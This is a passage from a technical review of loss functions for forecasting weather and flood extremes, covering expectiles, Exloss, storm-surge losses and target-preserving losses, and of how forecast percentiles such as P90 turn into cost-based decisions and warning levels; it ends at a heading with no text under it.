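Scheepens and colleagues also tried the squared error-relevance area (SERA), a loss that gives each outcome a relevance between 0 and 1. It sums the squared errors of all outcomes above a relevance cut-off, then integrates that sum over cut-offs from 0 to 1. An outcome with relevance 0.3 is counted for cut-offs up to 0.3, so the integral multiplies its squared error by 0.3. SERA is therefore squared error weighted by relevance.

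In one version, relevance was zero up to the 90th percentile and rose to 1 at the 99th, so errors on winds below the 90th percentile had no effect on training. Such a network learns roughly how strong the wind would be if it were in the top tenth. Its hit rate for winds above the 95th percentile was 94.5%, but 71.6% of the events it forecast did not happen.

### Expectiles

Quantile loss counts the outcomes on each side of the forecast and ignores their distance. Asymmetric squared error uses the distance too. At level τ the loss is

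- τ(y − q)² if y is at or above q
- (1 − τ)(q − y)² if y is below q

and its target is the τ expectile. At τ = 0.5 the two sides count equally and the target is the mean. At higher levels the expectile is the forecast at which τ times the total distance to the outcomes above equals 1 − τ times the total distance to the outcomes below.

In the running example, the 0.9 expectile is 62.1 mm. Only the 120 mm outcome lies above it, by 57.9 mm, and the other ten lie below it by a total of 521 mm. Multiplying 57.9 mm by 0.9 and 521 mm by 0.1 gives 52.1 mm in both cases.

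If the 120 mm becomes 240 mm, the 0.9 expectile rises to 118.9 mm, while P90 stays at 45 mm. Expectiles therefore depend on how severe the worst outcomes are. A model can learn them directly, whereas no loss has the average of the worst tenth of outcomes as its target. But a faulty gauge reading of 240 mm would move the expectile just as far as a real one.

The larger drawback is that the probability of exceeding an expectile depends on the shape of the distribution. The probability that rain exceeds the 0.9 expectile is 9% in the running example, but 13% if rainfall follows an exponential distribution and 19% if it follows a bell curve. Without knowing the shape, a forecaster can't tell a town how often to expect more rain than the forecast, or check the forecasts by counting exceedances. The forecaster has to check instead that, over many days, 0.9 times the average excess equals 0.1 times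 the average shortfall.

### Exloss and the case against squared error

In *ExtremeCast*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to derive how asymmetric the loss should be from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and other rare values. They trained their global weather model first with squared error and then with a new loss, Exloss.

Like Hunt, they start from the link between squared error and the bell curve. The highest temperature anywhere in the world on a given day is a maximum of many values, so it follows a lopsided extreme value distribution instead. If Y is that maximum, m the forecast of it and σ the distribution's scale, the matching loss is

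(Y − m)/σ + exp(−(Y − m)/σ) + log σ.

This loss is smallest at m = Y but rises faster above Y than below it. If the true maximum is 40°C, a forecast of 39.5°C has a lower loss than one of 40.5°C. Xu and colleagues conclude that models trained on squared error learn to forecast maxima that are too low.

The conclusion is true, but it does not follow from the argument. The lopsided curve is the loss of a model trained on the extreme value distribution. A model trained on squared error never uses that loss and still learns the mean.

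Suppose two towns each have the running example's rainfall distribution, independently of each other. The correct mean forecast is 20 mm for both, so the highest forecast is 20 mm. But the expected rainfall in whichever town turns out wetter is 34 mm, because either town may get the 120 mm. The highest of many correct mean forecasts is therefore usually below the highest outcome, and this gap is not evidence that any individual forecast is wrong.

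Exloss multiplies each error by a factor S before squaring it:

Exloss = ‖S × (forecast − observation)‖².

S is 100/81 when the observation is above the 90th percentile of the sample and the forecast is too low, or when the observation is below the 10th percentile and the forecast is too high. Otherwise S is 1.

Xu and colleagues set S by requiring the lopsided curve to enclose equal areas within a small distance on either side of its minimum. Their solution stretches errors on the low side by 10/9, which gives those squared errors a weight of 100/81, or 1.23. However, the correct solution to their equation is a stretch of about 1.02, which would justify a weight of only 1.03. The published formula also squares S = 100/81, which makes the weight 1.52. The factor is therefore best treated as a tuning choice.

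Exloss behaves like squared error on ordinary outcomes and like a mild expectile loss on extreme ones. With a threshold of 15 mm, the best Exloss forecast for the running example is 22.6 mm if the weight is 1.23 and 25.4 mm if it is 1.52. Neither forecast is the mean, a quantile or an expectile of that day's rain.

Xu and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn to see what each contributed. The other parts were a diffusion model, which adds fine detail to the forecast, and ExBooster, a step after training that adds random noise to each map fifty times and uses the results to widen the map's range of values. They scored five-day forecasts with the symmetric extremal dependence index, a detection score on which 1 is perfect.

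| Version | Temperature, 99.5th percentile | Wind speed, 99.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error only | 0.564 | 0.430 |
| Exloss | 0.622 | 0.516 |
| Exloss and ExBooster | 0.641 | 0.577 |
| Diffusion and ExBooster, no Exloss | 0.695 | 0.578 |
| All three | 0.711 | 0.606 |

Exloss helps in both comparisons, but its gain for wind shrinks from 0.086 when it is added to squared error alone to 0.028 when the other two parts are already there. ExBooster only stretches the values on each map and keeps the ranking of places, yet it still raises the wind score by 0.06. This suggests that much of the score depends on amplitude, which a modeller can add after training without the model learning anything about where storms will be.

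A second measure compared the high percentiles of whole forecast maps with those of the observed maps. It also rewards amplitude, since a map could score perfectly with its strongest winds in the wrong places. The overall errors were comparable to those of the best machine-learning models. All the results come from 2018, part of the period Xu and colleagues set aside for choosing between versions of the model, so they may slightly overstate the model's skill. None of the measures tests reliability.

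### The Enhanced Peak loss and an unequal test

Newer losses of the same general form do not use extreme value theory. *A New Loss Function for Enhancing Peak Prediction in Time Series Data* (2025) introduces the Enhanced Peak loss, which has a threshold T and two penalty factors, Fu and Fo. The loss is squared error below T. Above T, it multiplies the squared error by 1 + Fu if the forecast is too low and by 1 + Fo if it is too high.

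For emissions of nitrogen oxides at a forest site in Iowa, the best settings were Fu = 2 and Fo = 1.5, which gave observed peaks weights of 3 and 2.5. These weights differ little, so the loss mostly weights by observed intensity, with a slight upward tilt. With a threshold of 15 mm, the same factors would move the running example's forecast from 20 to 35.2 mm.

The researchers compared the Enhanced Peak loss with squared error, absolute error, quantile loss and the Huber loss, which is squared for small errors and linear for large ones. They trained each network eight to ten times. On emissions, the Enhanced Peak, quantile and Huber losses had similar overall scores, but the Enhanced Peak loss did best of the three on peaks. On streamflow simulated by a hydrological model from 200 synthetic storms, it matched quantile loss on peaks forecast one hour ahead and did better twelve hours ahead.

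This is a poor test of quantile loss because the main scores were the root mean squared error and R², the share of the variance that the forecasts explain, and both are best when a model forecasts the mean. The researchers searched for the quantile level that performed best and arrived at 0.7 for emissions and 0.8 for streamflow. The mean of skewed data lies at about these levels (in the running example, the 0.8 quantile and the mean are both 20 mm), so the search in effect turned quantile loss into a rough way of forecasting the mean.

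The comparison can still help someone who needs a single number with a small squared error. It can't show whether quantile loss produces a good estimate of the 0.8 quantile, because the researchers did not check whether streamflow stayed below the 0.8 output 80% of the time. A fair test would score that output with the 0.8 quantile loss. Scoring only the observed peaks would not be fair either, again because of the forecaster's dilemma.

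The Enhanced Peak loss also had three settings to tune, while each of the specialized losses it was compared with had one. For emissions, the researchers chose the range of thresholds after looking at a plot of the baseline's forecast errors, apparently from the test period.

The Huber loss did surprisingly well, given that it penalises over- and under-prediction equally and gives no extra weight to peaks. It came close to the Enhanced Peak loss on streamflow and was slightly ahead in a third experiment, on gold prices above 1,800, with an R² of 0.759 against 0.741. Quantile loss reached 0.195 and squared error −0.980 in that experiment. Much of the improvement over squared error may therefore come from steadier training, because a few huge errors no longer dominate the gradients.

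### Storm surges

A storm surge is the rise in sea level that wind and low pressure cause during a storm. Physical models simulate surges well but slowly, so researchers train neural networks as fast substitutes. Several teams have changed the loss to stop these networks from underestimating the highest surges.

Hermans, Ben Hammouda and colleagues (2025), in *Computing extreme storm surges in Europe using neural networks*, weighted squared errors by how rare the observed surge was. If p(y) is the density of observations near height y, scaled so that the commonest height has a density of 1, the weight is proportional to

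1 − α·p(y),

with a floor just above zero. At α = 0 all observations count equally. At α = 5, the highest value they tested, any height with more than a fifth of the peak density counts for practically nothing. If surges followed a bell curve, about 7% of the observations would be left to train on, including unusually low water levels, which are rare too.

Each of nine tide gauges, from Stavanger in Norway to Alicante in Spain, had its own network. Raising the weight α from 0 to 5 reduced the error on surges above the 99th percentile by 29% on average. As with the wind networks, both the hit rate and the false alarm ratio rose. The F1 score, which combines the two, improved by 9% on average in the best networks. This gain is more trustworthy because false alarms lower the F1 score but do not affect the error on observed extremes. Setting α to 1 raised the median F1 score at every gauge, whereas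 larger values helped at some gauges and hurt at others.

Changing the network to one that could use spatial patterns in the weather maps reduced error on extremes by a further 5% and raised the F1 score by 12%. This network came close to a leading physical model, the Global Tide and Surge Model, at seven of the nine gauges. Above the 99.9th percentile, however, the networks still underestimated most surges, and more severely than the physical model did. The physical model used hourly weather data and the networks only three-hourly data, which may explain part of the gap.

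*PACT* (2026), another fast substitute for a surge model, adds a second squared error averaged only over the cases in the tail. This also weights cases by intensity, and the weights can be larger than they look. If 5% of the cases are in the tail and the two averages count equally, each tail case counts 21 times as much as an ordinary one.

In *A Deep Learning Framework for Extreme Storm Surge Modeling*, Longo, Ficchì and colleagues (2026) trained networks to reproduce the Global Tide and Surge Model for New York City. Their loss adds one sixth of a quantile loss at level 0.25 to five sixths of an expectile loss at level 0.82. The quantile part pulls forecasts down, while the expectile part pulls them up. They chose these weights and levels by trial and error, and they state that the combined loss targets neither a quantile nor an expectile.

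The best forecast under this loss depends on the units of the data. The quantile part grows in proportion to the error and the expectile part with its square, so the expectile part dominates when the errors are numerically large. In the running example, the best forecast is 44.3 mm if we record the rain in millimetres, but 4 mm if we record it in metres. Anyone who uses the loss has to retune it for the scale of their own data.

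Longo and colleagues' networks trained on squared error had a 14% lower squared error than those trained on the mixture, while the networks trained on the mixture had a 25% lower quantile loss at level 0.9. As theory predicts, each group did better on the score closer to its own training loss. The lower quantile loss shows that the mixture's forecasts lie closer to P90, but it does not show that surges exceed them one time in ten.

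Longo and colleagues mainly wanted realistic return levels, such as the 100-year surge, and they report that the mixture improved these. A return level depends on the distribution of surges over many years. Correct mean forecasts vary less than real surges, so return levels calculated from them are too low. A loss that stretches the high forecasts can correct this, even if the resulting forecast for any single day has no clear meaning.

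A modeller can pursue the same goal more directly by adding a penalty for any difference between the percentiles of all forecasts and those of all observations. This penalty is not enough on its own, because a forecaster who issued past surges in random order would score very well on it.

### Losses that keep their target

It is also possible to emphasise extremes without changing what the forecast means, if the weight depends on the forecast and not on the observation. Papacharalampous, Marra and colleagues (2026) compare such losses in *Evaluating loss functions for extreme streamflow predictions*. For the mean they use the Bregman family. With z as the forecast and φ as any convex function, its members are

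φ(y) − φ(z) − φ′(z)(y − z).

If φ is a power function with exponent a, suitably scaled, the slope of this loss is zᵃ⁻²(z − y). At a = 2 the loss is half the squared error. At a = 4 each error has weight z², so errors influence training most where the forecast is high. On any one day the forecast is a single number, so all eleven outcomes get the same weight, and the best forecast for the running example is 20 mm for every a.

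The Tweedie loss that Hunt used for rain over Beijing belongs to the same family, with *a* between 0 and 1, and it beat squared error at detecting heavy rain. So a larger *a* does not always help with extremes. The best value depends on the noise in the data and on where the model fits badly.

The matching family for quantiles is generalized piecewise linear loss, which applies quantile loss to transformed values. Papacharalampous and colleagues use the logarithm, square and cube of the values, as well as the unchanged values. Cubing stretches the differences between high flows, so those differences count more.

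Both families include a loss that looks only at what happens above a threshold θ. For the mean it works as follows:

| Case | Loss |
|---|---|
| Forecast and observation both above θ | (y − z)² |
| Forecast above, observation below (false alarm) | (y − z)² − (y − θ)² |
| Forecast below, observation above (missed extreme) | (y − θ)² |
| Both below | 0 |

With θ at 15 mm, the total loss over the running example's eleven outcomes is 11,675 for a forecast of 20 mm, the mean, and 11,950 for any forecast below 15 mm. For 41.7 mm, the forecast that came from weighting the observations, it is about 16,900. The loss ignores ordinary weather but is still lowest at the mean, because it penalises false alarms. It can't replace ordinary losses in training, since it gives the same loss to all forecasts below the threshold and a model would learn nothing about everyday conditions.

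Papacharalampous and colleagues tried the families on GR4J, a conventional model that turns daily rainfall into river flow. They used twenty years of daily data from one case and fitted the model's parameters separately for the mean, the median and P90, with four losses for each. They then scored every version with all four losses and with the threshold loss, setting θ at the 95th percentile of flows in the training period.

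They also checked whether each forecast still had its intended meaning. For the mean, the average of z − y should be zero. For P90, the flow should be at or below the forecast 90% of the time. A loss that changes the target usually fails this check, so including it would have made the studies of wind, emissions and surges above easier to interpret.

They recommend transformed losses for predicting extremes and advise modellers to specify both the target and the exact loss. They also warn that uncertainty may notably affect the results of a single case, especially in the test period. Twenty years of daily flows contain only about 365 days above the 95th percentile, many of them from the same floods. They plan to repeat the comparison on a large set of rivers.

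## Choosing the percentiles and turning them into warnings

The level chosen for a quantile loss should depend on how forecast errors would harm the people who use the forecast. Two people who rely on the same model may need different percentiles.

### How much protection to buy

Suppose a town hires pumps to handle the rain forecast for a storm. Each millimetre of pumping capacity costs 1,000, and each millimetre of rain beyond that capacity causes 10,000 of damage. Over-forecasting by a millimetre wastes 1,000 in hire. Under-forecasting by a millimetre causes 10,000 of damage but saves 1,000 in hire, so it costs 9,000, nine times as much.

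Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs (2015), in *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value*, solve this problem in general. Let C be the cost of protecting against one unit, L the loss from one unprotected unit, x the level of protection and y the outcome. Compared with perfect foresight, the extra expense is

- C(x − y) if the protection is too high
- (L − C)(y − x) if it is too low

Dividing both lines by L gives quantile loss at level τ = 1 − C/L, so the cheapest level of protection is the τ quantile. For the town, τ is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the best single forecast is P90. If a unit of under-forecast costs k times as much as a unit of over-forecast, the best quantile level is k/(k + 1). That is the median when the two cost the same, P75 when k is 3 and P99 when k is 99.

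On a day like the running example, pumps for the P90 of 45 mm would cost the town 93,000 more on average than perfect foresight. That excess would be 114,000 with pumps for the mean of 20 mm and 149,000 with pumps for the median of 5 mm.

### Whether to act at all

Many decisions are yes or no. Suppose a factory can put up flood barriers for 100,000 and prevent a loss of 1 million. If it acts, it spends 100,000 whether or not a flood comes. If it does nothing, its average loss is 1 million times the probability of a flood. The two are equal at a probability of 10%, so the factory should act when the probability is higher. In general, the break-even probability is the cost-loss ratio, C/L, where C is the cost of acting and L is the loss that acting prevents.

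This rule is the same as acting when P90 is above the level at which the factory floods. P90 is above that level exactly when the water has less than a 90% chance of staying at or below it, and so more than a 10% chance of exceeding it.

On the example day, a factory that floods at 100 mm has a one in eleven chance of flooding. Its expected loss is 91,000, so it should not spend 100,000 on barriers. A factory that floods at 40 mm has a two in eleven chance and an expected loss of 182,000, so it should. Comparing P90 with each threshold leads to the same decisions, because P90 is below 100 mm and above 40 mm.

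Both factories can use the same P90 because they have the same cost-loss ratio. If barriers cost the second factory 300,000, it would need P70, which is only 12 mm, so it should not act. People who share a cost-loss ratio can use the same quantile even if their danger levels differ. People who share a danger level but have different cost-loss ratios can all use the probability of exceeding that level.

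Ehm and colleagues proved that quantile loss is the sum of the penalties for yes-or-no decisions at every possible threshold, with a penalty of τ for a missed event and 1 − τ for a false alarm. This explains why the loss suits such decisions. If the forecast is 45 mm and 120 mm falls, the forecast misses every threshold between the two, a range of 75 mm. At τ = 0.9 the loss is 75 × 0.9 = 67.5, as calculated earlier. A model trained on quantile loss at level 0.9 is therefore trained for everyone with a cost-loss ratio of 10%, whatever their danger level.

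All this assumes a reliable forecast. If rain exceeds a model's P90 one day in five, a factory that relies on that P90 will act only when the true chance is above about 20%, and will go unprotected on days when barriers would have saved more than they cost.

### Warnings that are usually false

If a factory acts whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 10%, warnings issued just above that threshold will be false almost nine times in ten, but they are still worth acting on. Over eleven days like the example, the factory that floods at 40 mm would spend 1.1 million on barriers and need them only twice, but without barriers it would lose 2 million.

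In a reliable forecast, more certain warnings come true more often, so the overall false alarm ratio under this rule should be below 90%. Van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon measured a ratio of 79% for their P90 output, for rain of at least 10 mm per hour, which is not a fault in itself.

The costs and benefits of public warnings are harder to estimate, because people may stop responding after too many false alarms. If half of them ignore a warning, it prevents only half the loss, and the break-even probability doubles. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021) discuss this problem for the Australian Bureau of Meteorology in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*. They cite an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn in which false alarms reduced trust only moderately, while well-explained probabilities increased it by more.

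Two years of daily rainfall forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales illustrate the trade-off. The example assumes that a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, so a warning is issued when P75 exceeds a danger level. The table compares the Bureau's automated forecasts with the official ones, which meteorologists edit by hand, on warnings of more than 100 mm one day ahead.

| | Automated | Official |
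|---|---|---|
| Warnings issued | 48 | 219 |
| Events caught, out of 114 | 27 (24%) | 65 (57%) |
| False warnings | 21 (44%) | 154 (70%) |

The official forecasts had a higher hit rate, catching more than twice as many events as the automated system, but they raised seven times as many false alarms. Taggart and colleagues added up the penalties for all errors, including those at a lower warning level of 50 mm, and found no statistically significant difference between the two systems. Misses made up 87% of the automated system's penalty and 49% of the official forecasts' penalty.

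The official forecasts would have had a 7% lower penalty if the Bureau had warned on their P66 instead of their P75, because their upper percentiles were too high. The automated forecasts did best with P84, because their upper percentiles were too low.

Performance targets can also lead forecasters to depart from the cost rule. Each year, the Bureau aimed for a hit rate of at least 70% and a false alarm ratio of at most 40% for its fire weather warnings. Taggart and colleagues point out that a forecaster with a comfortable hit rate but too many false alarms late in the year would do best to warn only when a fire weather event is almost certain.

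The threat score creates a different problem, because the warning threshold that maximises it does not depend on what a miss or a false alarm costs. To maximise the score, a forecaster should warn when the probability of the event exceeds h/(2h + m + f), where h, m and f are the numbers of hits, misses and false alarms so far. This threshold is 28% for a forecaster with a threat score of 0.38, and lower for a less skilful forecaster with a lower score.

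### From percentiles to warning levels

Weather services often combine several probabilities with several degrees of severity. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, describe such a scheme, with an example for 24-hour rainfall in Sydney. The severity thresholds are 100, 150 and 200 mm. For each one, the forecaster judges whether the chance of exceeding it is below 10%, 10–40%, 40–70% or at least 70%. A table assigns a colour to each combination of threshold and probability, and the public warning uses the most serious of the three resulting colours.

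The three cut-offs correspond to P90, P60 and P30. In the running example, the chance of more than 100 mm is 9%, just too low for a warning. On the stormy day from the first section, it is 18%, high enough for a yellow warning.

Each severity category must include all the worse ones. Suppose a warning is issued when the probability of any category reaches 10%, and a forecaster gives a 9% chance each to moderate, severe and extreme rain. If the categories are separate, there is no warning, even though the chance of at least moderate rain is 27%. A much less threatening forecast, with an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse, would bring a yellow warning.

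The European Flood Awareness System (EFAS) has stricter criteria. It sends a formal notification when a probabilistic forecast gives at least a 30% chance of exceeding the five-year flood level in three consecutive model runs and one of its single-valued forecasts also exceeds that level. The 30% rule alone is equivalent to checking whether P70 reaches the five-year level. EFAS requests satellite images of an expected flood in advance only if the median forecast exceeds the 20-year level.

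The best percentile can also change with lead time. Taggart and colleagues considered a service that warns of more than 50 mm of rain one day ahead if the chance is at least 25%, and calculated how high the chance should be for it to warn two days ahead. They assumed that withdrawing an early warning is 15 times as bad as not warning early and then having to warn a day later. The best cut-off for the early warning was 35% for the automated forecasts and 40% for the official ones, which changed more from one day to the next.

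### Reading P10 and P90 together

If both percentiles are reliable, 80% of outcomes should fall between P10 and P90. The National Weather Service's *Probabilistic Winter Forecasting*, a guide for the public, calls them the "low end" and "high end" values. A wider gap between them means a more uncertain forecast. In an example from the agency's *Probabilistic Snowfall*, the expected snowfall at Jackson, Wyoming, is 2.5 inches and the range is 1 to 4 inches.

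The median alone can hide a large difference in risk, as comparing the running example with a steady day shows. On the steady day, the eleven equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8 and 9 mm.

| Day | P10 | Median | P90 | Chance of more than 40 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady day | 3 mm | 5 mm | 8 mm | none |
| Running example | 1 mm | 5 mm | 45 mm | 2 in 11 |

In the running example, P90 is 40 mm above the median while P10 is only 4 mm below it, so almost all the uncertainty is about how much wetter the day could be. If the median stays at 5 mm from one forecast to the next while P90 goes from 8 to 45 mm, the risk of flooding has risen, but someone who saw only the medians would treat the two forecasts alike.

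For drought, low river flow and cold, the danger is in low values, so the percentile to use is P10. A water company that promises more water than the river delivers may lose nine times as much per unit as one that promises too little. The cost rule then gives 1/(9 + 1) = 0.1, so the company should plan on P10. Likewise, a fruit grower who should act at a 10% chance of frost can act when the P10 of the night's minimum temperature falls to freezing.

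Labels can cause confusion because some services state the chance of exceeding a value rather than the chance of staying below it. On the National Weather Service's *Snow Amount Potential* page, the low-end map is labeled "9 in 10 Chance (90%) of Higher Snowfall". It shows P10, but a hurried reader might mistake it for P90.

### P90 is neither the worst case nor a scenario

The National Hurricane Center's *Potential Storm Surge Flooding Map* (2016) shows, for each place on the US Atlantic and Gulf coasts, the water height that a storm has about a 10% chance of exceeding there. The Center calls this a "reasonable worst-case scenario". UCAR, a consortium of American universities, stresses in its training material that it is not an absolute worst case.

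P90 can be far below the worst case. In the running example, they are 45 mm and 120 mm. Someone who protects only up to P90 should also expect rain to exceed that level from time to time. The chance of this happening at least once in ten independent days is 65%.

The word "scenario" is also misleading. To make the map, the Center simulates hundreds of storms with different tracks, strengths and sizes, then finds the 10% exceedance height separately for each place, so neighbouring values may come from different storms. Suppose a hurricane has a 15% chance of hitting each of two towns but cannot hit both, and the surge is 3 metres wherever it hits. P90 is then 3 metres in both towns, although no storm could flood both. An emergency manager who read the map as a single event would send help to both towns when only one could need it.

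Looking at each town's P90 separately can also understate the overall risk. If the hurricane could hit at most one of ten towns, each with a chance of 8%, P90 would be zero in every town, even though the chance that it hits one of them is 80%.

The same problem arises over time. A curve joining the P90 values for each of the next twelve hours describes a storm with twelve heavy hours in a row, which may be far less likely than one in ten. The National Weather Service office in Fort Worth, Texas, warns in its training slides that range forecasts apply to only one time and one location. The office stopped showing temperature ranges this way because many people mistook them for the day's high and low.

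### Adding percentiles across places

A flood forecaster often needs the total flow from several sub-catchments, the smaller areas that drain into one river. Adding a given percentile of each sub-catchment's flow usually doesn't give that percentile of the total, although adding the means gives the mean total.

Suppose four sub-catchments have independent, normally distributed forecast errors with a standard deviation of 10. Each P90 lies 1.28 standard deviations, or 12.8 units, above its mean, so the four P90s add up to 51.3 above the mean of the total. However, independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is 10 × √4 = 20, and its P90 is only 25.6 above the mean. The total would exceed the summed P90s about once in 190 forecasts instead of once in ten.

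How far off the sum is depends on the correlation between the errors.

| Correlation between any two sub-catchments | P90 margin of the total |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25.6 |
| 0.5 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 51.3 |

Adding the P90s is correct only in the last row, where the errors always rise and fall together.

With skewed outcomes, the sum of the P90s can also be too low. Suppose two sub-catchments independently have the rainfall distribution of the running example. Their P90s add up to 90 mm, but the P90 of their total is 124 mm. Each has a 9% chance of getting 120 mm, which is too small to affect its own P90, but there is a 17% chance that at least one of them gets it, which is enough to raise the P90 of the total.

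Ruparell, Hascoet and colleagues (2026) tested the two extreme assumptions on Japanese rivers in *Joint distribution of upstream runoff governs downstream river-discharge prediction uncertainty*. They trained neural networks to forecast the distribution of runoff, ran them on each sub-catchment and used a routing model to carry the water downstream. One version combined random draws from each sub-catchment, which assumes the sub-catchments are independent. The other combined draws at the same percentile everywhere, which amounts to adding the P90s. They also ran the networks on whole basins, which required no adding.

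At the median of 793 gauges, the range that should have held 90% of observed flows held 36% when sub-catchments were treated as independent, 77% when they were combined by matching percentiles, and 78% with the whole-basin forecast. These figures are for the networks that assumed a particular distribution shape, but the order was the same for the other networks. The two ways of combining sub-catchments had equally accurate average forecasts, so checking only the mean would not have revealed the low coverage.

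Adding percentiles caused much smaller errors than assuming independence, because neighbouring sub-catchments tend to have the same weather. The error from adding percentiles grows with the distance between sub-catchments. On the Kitakami River, which has 235 gauges upstream, the matched percentiles gave too wide a range, while the independent draws gave one so narrow that it missed the observed flow entirely. Ruparell and colleagues expect matching to work less well in climates where small thunderstorms bring most of the rain, since a storm over one sub-catchment may mean less rain over the next.

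Forecasting the total directly is the safest choice. If forecasts are needed at every point on the river, the model has to learn how the sub-catchments vary together.

### A flood indicator for Australian rivers

*QDeepGR4J* (2025) turns quantile forecasts into flood labels. The model combines a neural network with GR4J, the conventional river-flow model from the previous section, which has four adjustable parameters and tracks soil moisture to determine how much rain runs off. The researchers first fitted GR4J to each river. They then gave its soil-moisture calculations and seven days of weather data to a network that forecasts flow for the next three days. They trained separate networks for the 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 quantiles.

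The data came from CAMELS-AUS, which covers 222 Australian catchments without major dams or diversions. The researchers used the years 1980 to 2014, the first 60% for training and the rest for testing. They began with South Australia, where an LSTM, a neural network with a memory for sequences, did better than three other designs. They then compared the hybrid model with a plain LSTM in seven states and territories, using the five stations in each where the largest share of rain becomes river flow.

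The hybrid's median forecast was more accurate in all seven regions. The interval score for the range between P5 and P95 is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which an observation falls outside it. This equals 20 times the sum of the quantile losses at the two levels, so it is a fair test of those percentiles. On this score, the hybrid did better in six regions but slightly worse in Queensland (12.12 against 11.90).

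For the flood labels, the researchers fitted a generalized extreme value distribution, the standard model for yearly maxima, to estimate the level that the river's yearly maximum exceeds, for example, once in five years on average. The label depends on which percentile passes that level on at least one of the three forecast days.

| Flood risk | Percentile above the flood level | Chance of a flood on the likeliest day |
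|---|---|---|
| High | P5 | more than 95% |
| Moderate | Median | 50–95% |
| Low | P95 | 5–50% |
| Unlikely | None | 5% or less |

The last column follows from the definition of a quantile if the forecasts are reliable. The labels fit the cost rule badly. The factory that should act at a 10% chance would have to respond to "Low" risk, which could mean 6% or 49%. If it waited for "High", it would act only when a flood was almost certain. Adding P90 and P75 would divide the "Low" category more usefully.

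The labels also treat the three days separately. If each day had an independent 4% chance of a flood, the chance over all three would be almost 12%, but the label would be "Unlikely". Real floods often last several days, which brings the three-day chance closer to the daily one.

The researchers tested the labels at six stations near the Queensland coast. They counted a flood as forecast if any of the three percentiles passed the flood level, so even a "Low" label was enough. The table gives the hybrid model's hit rates for floods of different rarity.

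| River | 3-year flood | 5-year | 7-year | 10-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert | 96% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Don | 92% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Gregory | 75% | 50% | 60% | 0% |
| Carmila Creek | 80% | 63% | 33% | no result |
| Barambah Creek | 100% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| Isis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

The plain LSTM detected 93% of three-year floods on the Herbert and 96% on Barambah Creek, but no floods of any size in the other cases. The hybrid is clearly better at detection. The results for the rarest floods are erratic because a test period of about 14 years should contain only one or two ten-year floods at each station.

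But the researchers report no false alarm ratio, so the high hit rates could partly reflect over-warning. They acknowledge that the hybrid greatly overestimates some peaks, including one on the Herbert in early 2008 that led to false alerts. They also found that the range can widen too much towards the third day, which makes false alarms more likely. They didn't count how often the flow exceeded P95 either, so we can't tell from the hit rates whether the warnings are worth acting on. For someone with a cost-loss ratio of 5%, they would be if more than one in twenty came true.

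## Training on several percentiles, including ones rarer than the data can show

A model that serves people with different cost-loss ratios has to forecast several percentiles. A factory that should act at a 10% chance of flooding needs P90. A chemical plant that should act at a 0.1% chance needs P99.9, which is exceeded on one day in a thousand. A neural network can learn P90 directly by training with quantile loss, but so few observations exceed P99.9 that the modeller must add an assumption about the shape of the tail.

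### One network with several outputs

The usual network has one output per percentile. The outputs share the inner layers, which turn the day's inputs into useful features, and differ only in the last layer. For each training day, the algorithm compares every output with the same observation, calculates the quantile loss of each output at its own level, and adds the results:

total loss = Σ λⱼ × (quantile loss of output j at level τⱼ).

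The weights λⱼ change each percentile's influence on the shared layers, but not its target.

Brettin and Zanna set each weight to the inverse of the loss that a correct quantile would have on average, so that all nineteen of their levels would count equally. They worked this out for a bell curve, which makes the weight proportional to exp(z²/2), where z is the standard bell curve's quantile at that level. The median gets weight 1, P10 and P90 get 2.3, and P5 and P95 get 3.9. (The printed formula lacks the square. Anyone who copied it would give P5 less than half the median's weight.)

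Bell-curve weights suit temperature better than rain. In the running example, P90 already counts as much as the median, and the weights would make it count more than twice as much as the median. In Brettin and Zanna's tests, the choice of weights made little difference.

They also found that training all the outputs on squared error for the first few passes through the data as a warm-up, then switching to quantile loss, tended to give sharper distributions.

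Training on log(1 + rain) preserves the quantiles the model is trained to predict, though it would not preserve the mean. It also divides the slope of the quantile loss by 1 plus the forecast, so a 1 mm error counts about a fifteenth as much when the forecast is 45 mm as when it is 2 mm. This makes training steadier, but a network of limited capacity will fit dry situations more carefully than wet ones, and flood forecasters want the reverse.

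### Dry days

When most days in a given forecast situation are dry, the true median rainfall is 0 mm, so a network that forecasts a median of zero is correct. If 70% of those days are dry, every quantile up to P70 is 0 mm and only the higher ones are above zero.

An ordinary network output can take any value, so it tends to be slightly above or below zero when it should be exactly zero. One solution is to forecast a hidden quantity, as Friederichs and Hense did, and report zero whenever it is negative. This conversion preserves quantiles because the reported value never decreases as the hidden quantity increases. *Modeling Censored Mobility Demand through Quantile Regression Neural Networks* (2021) applies the idea to neural networks. In its simulated data, where zero replaced about 30% of the values, networks could predict better if their training took the cut-off into account.

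With this method, when the hidden output is negative, small changes to it leave the reported forecast at zero. The loss then has no slope, so the network learns nothing from that case, even if heavy rain falls. Replacing the sharp corner at zero with a smooth curve avoids this.

A modeller can also split the problem, forecasting the probability p of any rain and then the percentiles of the amount on wet days. The overall τ quantile is the wet-day quantile at level

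1 − (1 − τ)/p,

or zero if this number is negative. With a 30% chance of rain, the overall P90 is the wet-day P67. On the calm day from the first section, three of the eleven totals are wet (1, 2 and 6 mm), so p is 3/11 and the level is 0.63. The wet-day quantile at that level is 2 mm, which matches the day's P90. Someone who skipped the conversion would issue the wet-day P90 of 6 mm, three times too much.

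Wet-day percentiles also depend on the instrument, because gauges miss very light rain. *Double zero-inflated spatio-temporal modeling of daily precipitation under detection thresholds* (2026) reports that the true 0.90 quantile was 19–21% lower than the observed one across the region it studied. The gap presumably concerns wet days only. Recording very light rain as zero removes those days from the wet days and so raises the wet-day percentiles, but it cannot change the 0.90 quantile of all days if that quantile is well above the detection limit.

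Some models handle dry days through the loss. *MZ-Rain* (2026), which makes short-term rain forecasts at weather stations, combines a Tweedie loss with the extra task of predicting whether it will rain. This combination accounts for days with zero rain, but it does not supply percentiles because the Tweedie loss targets the mean.

### When percentiles cross

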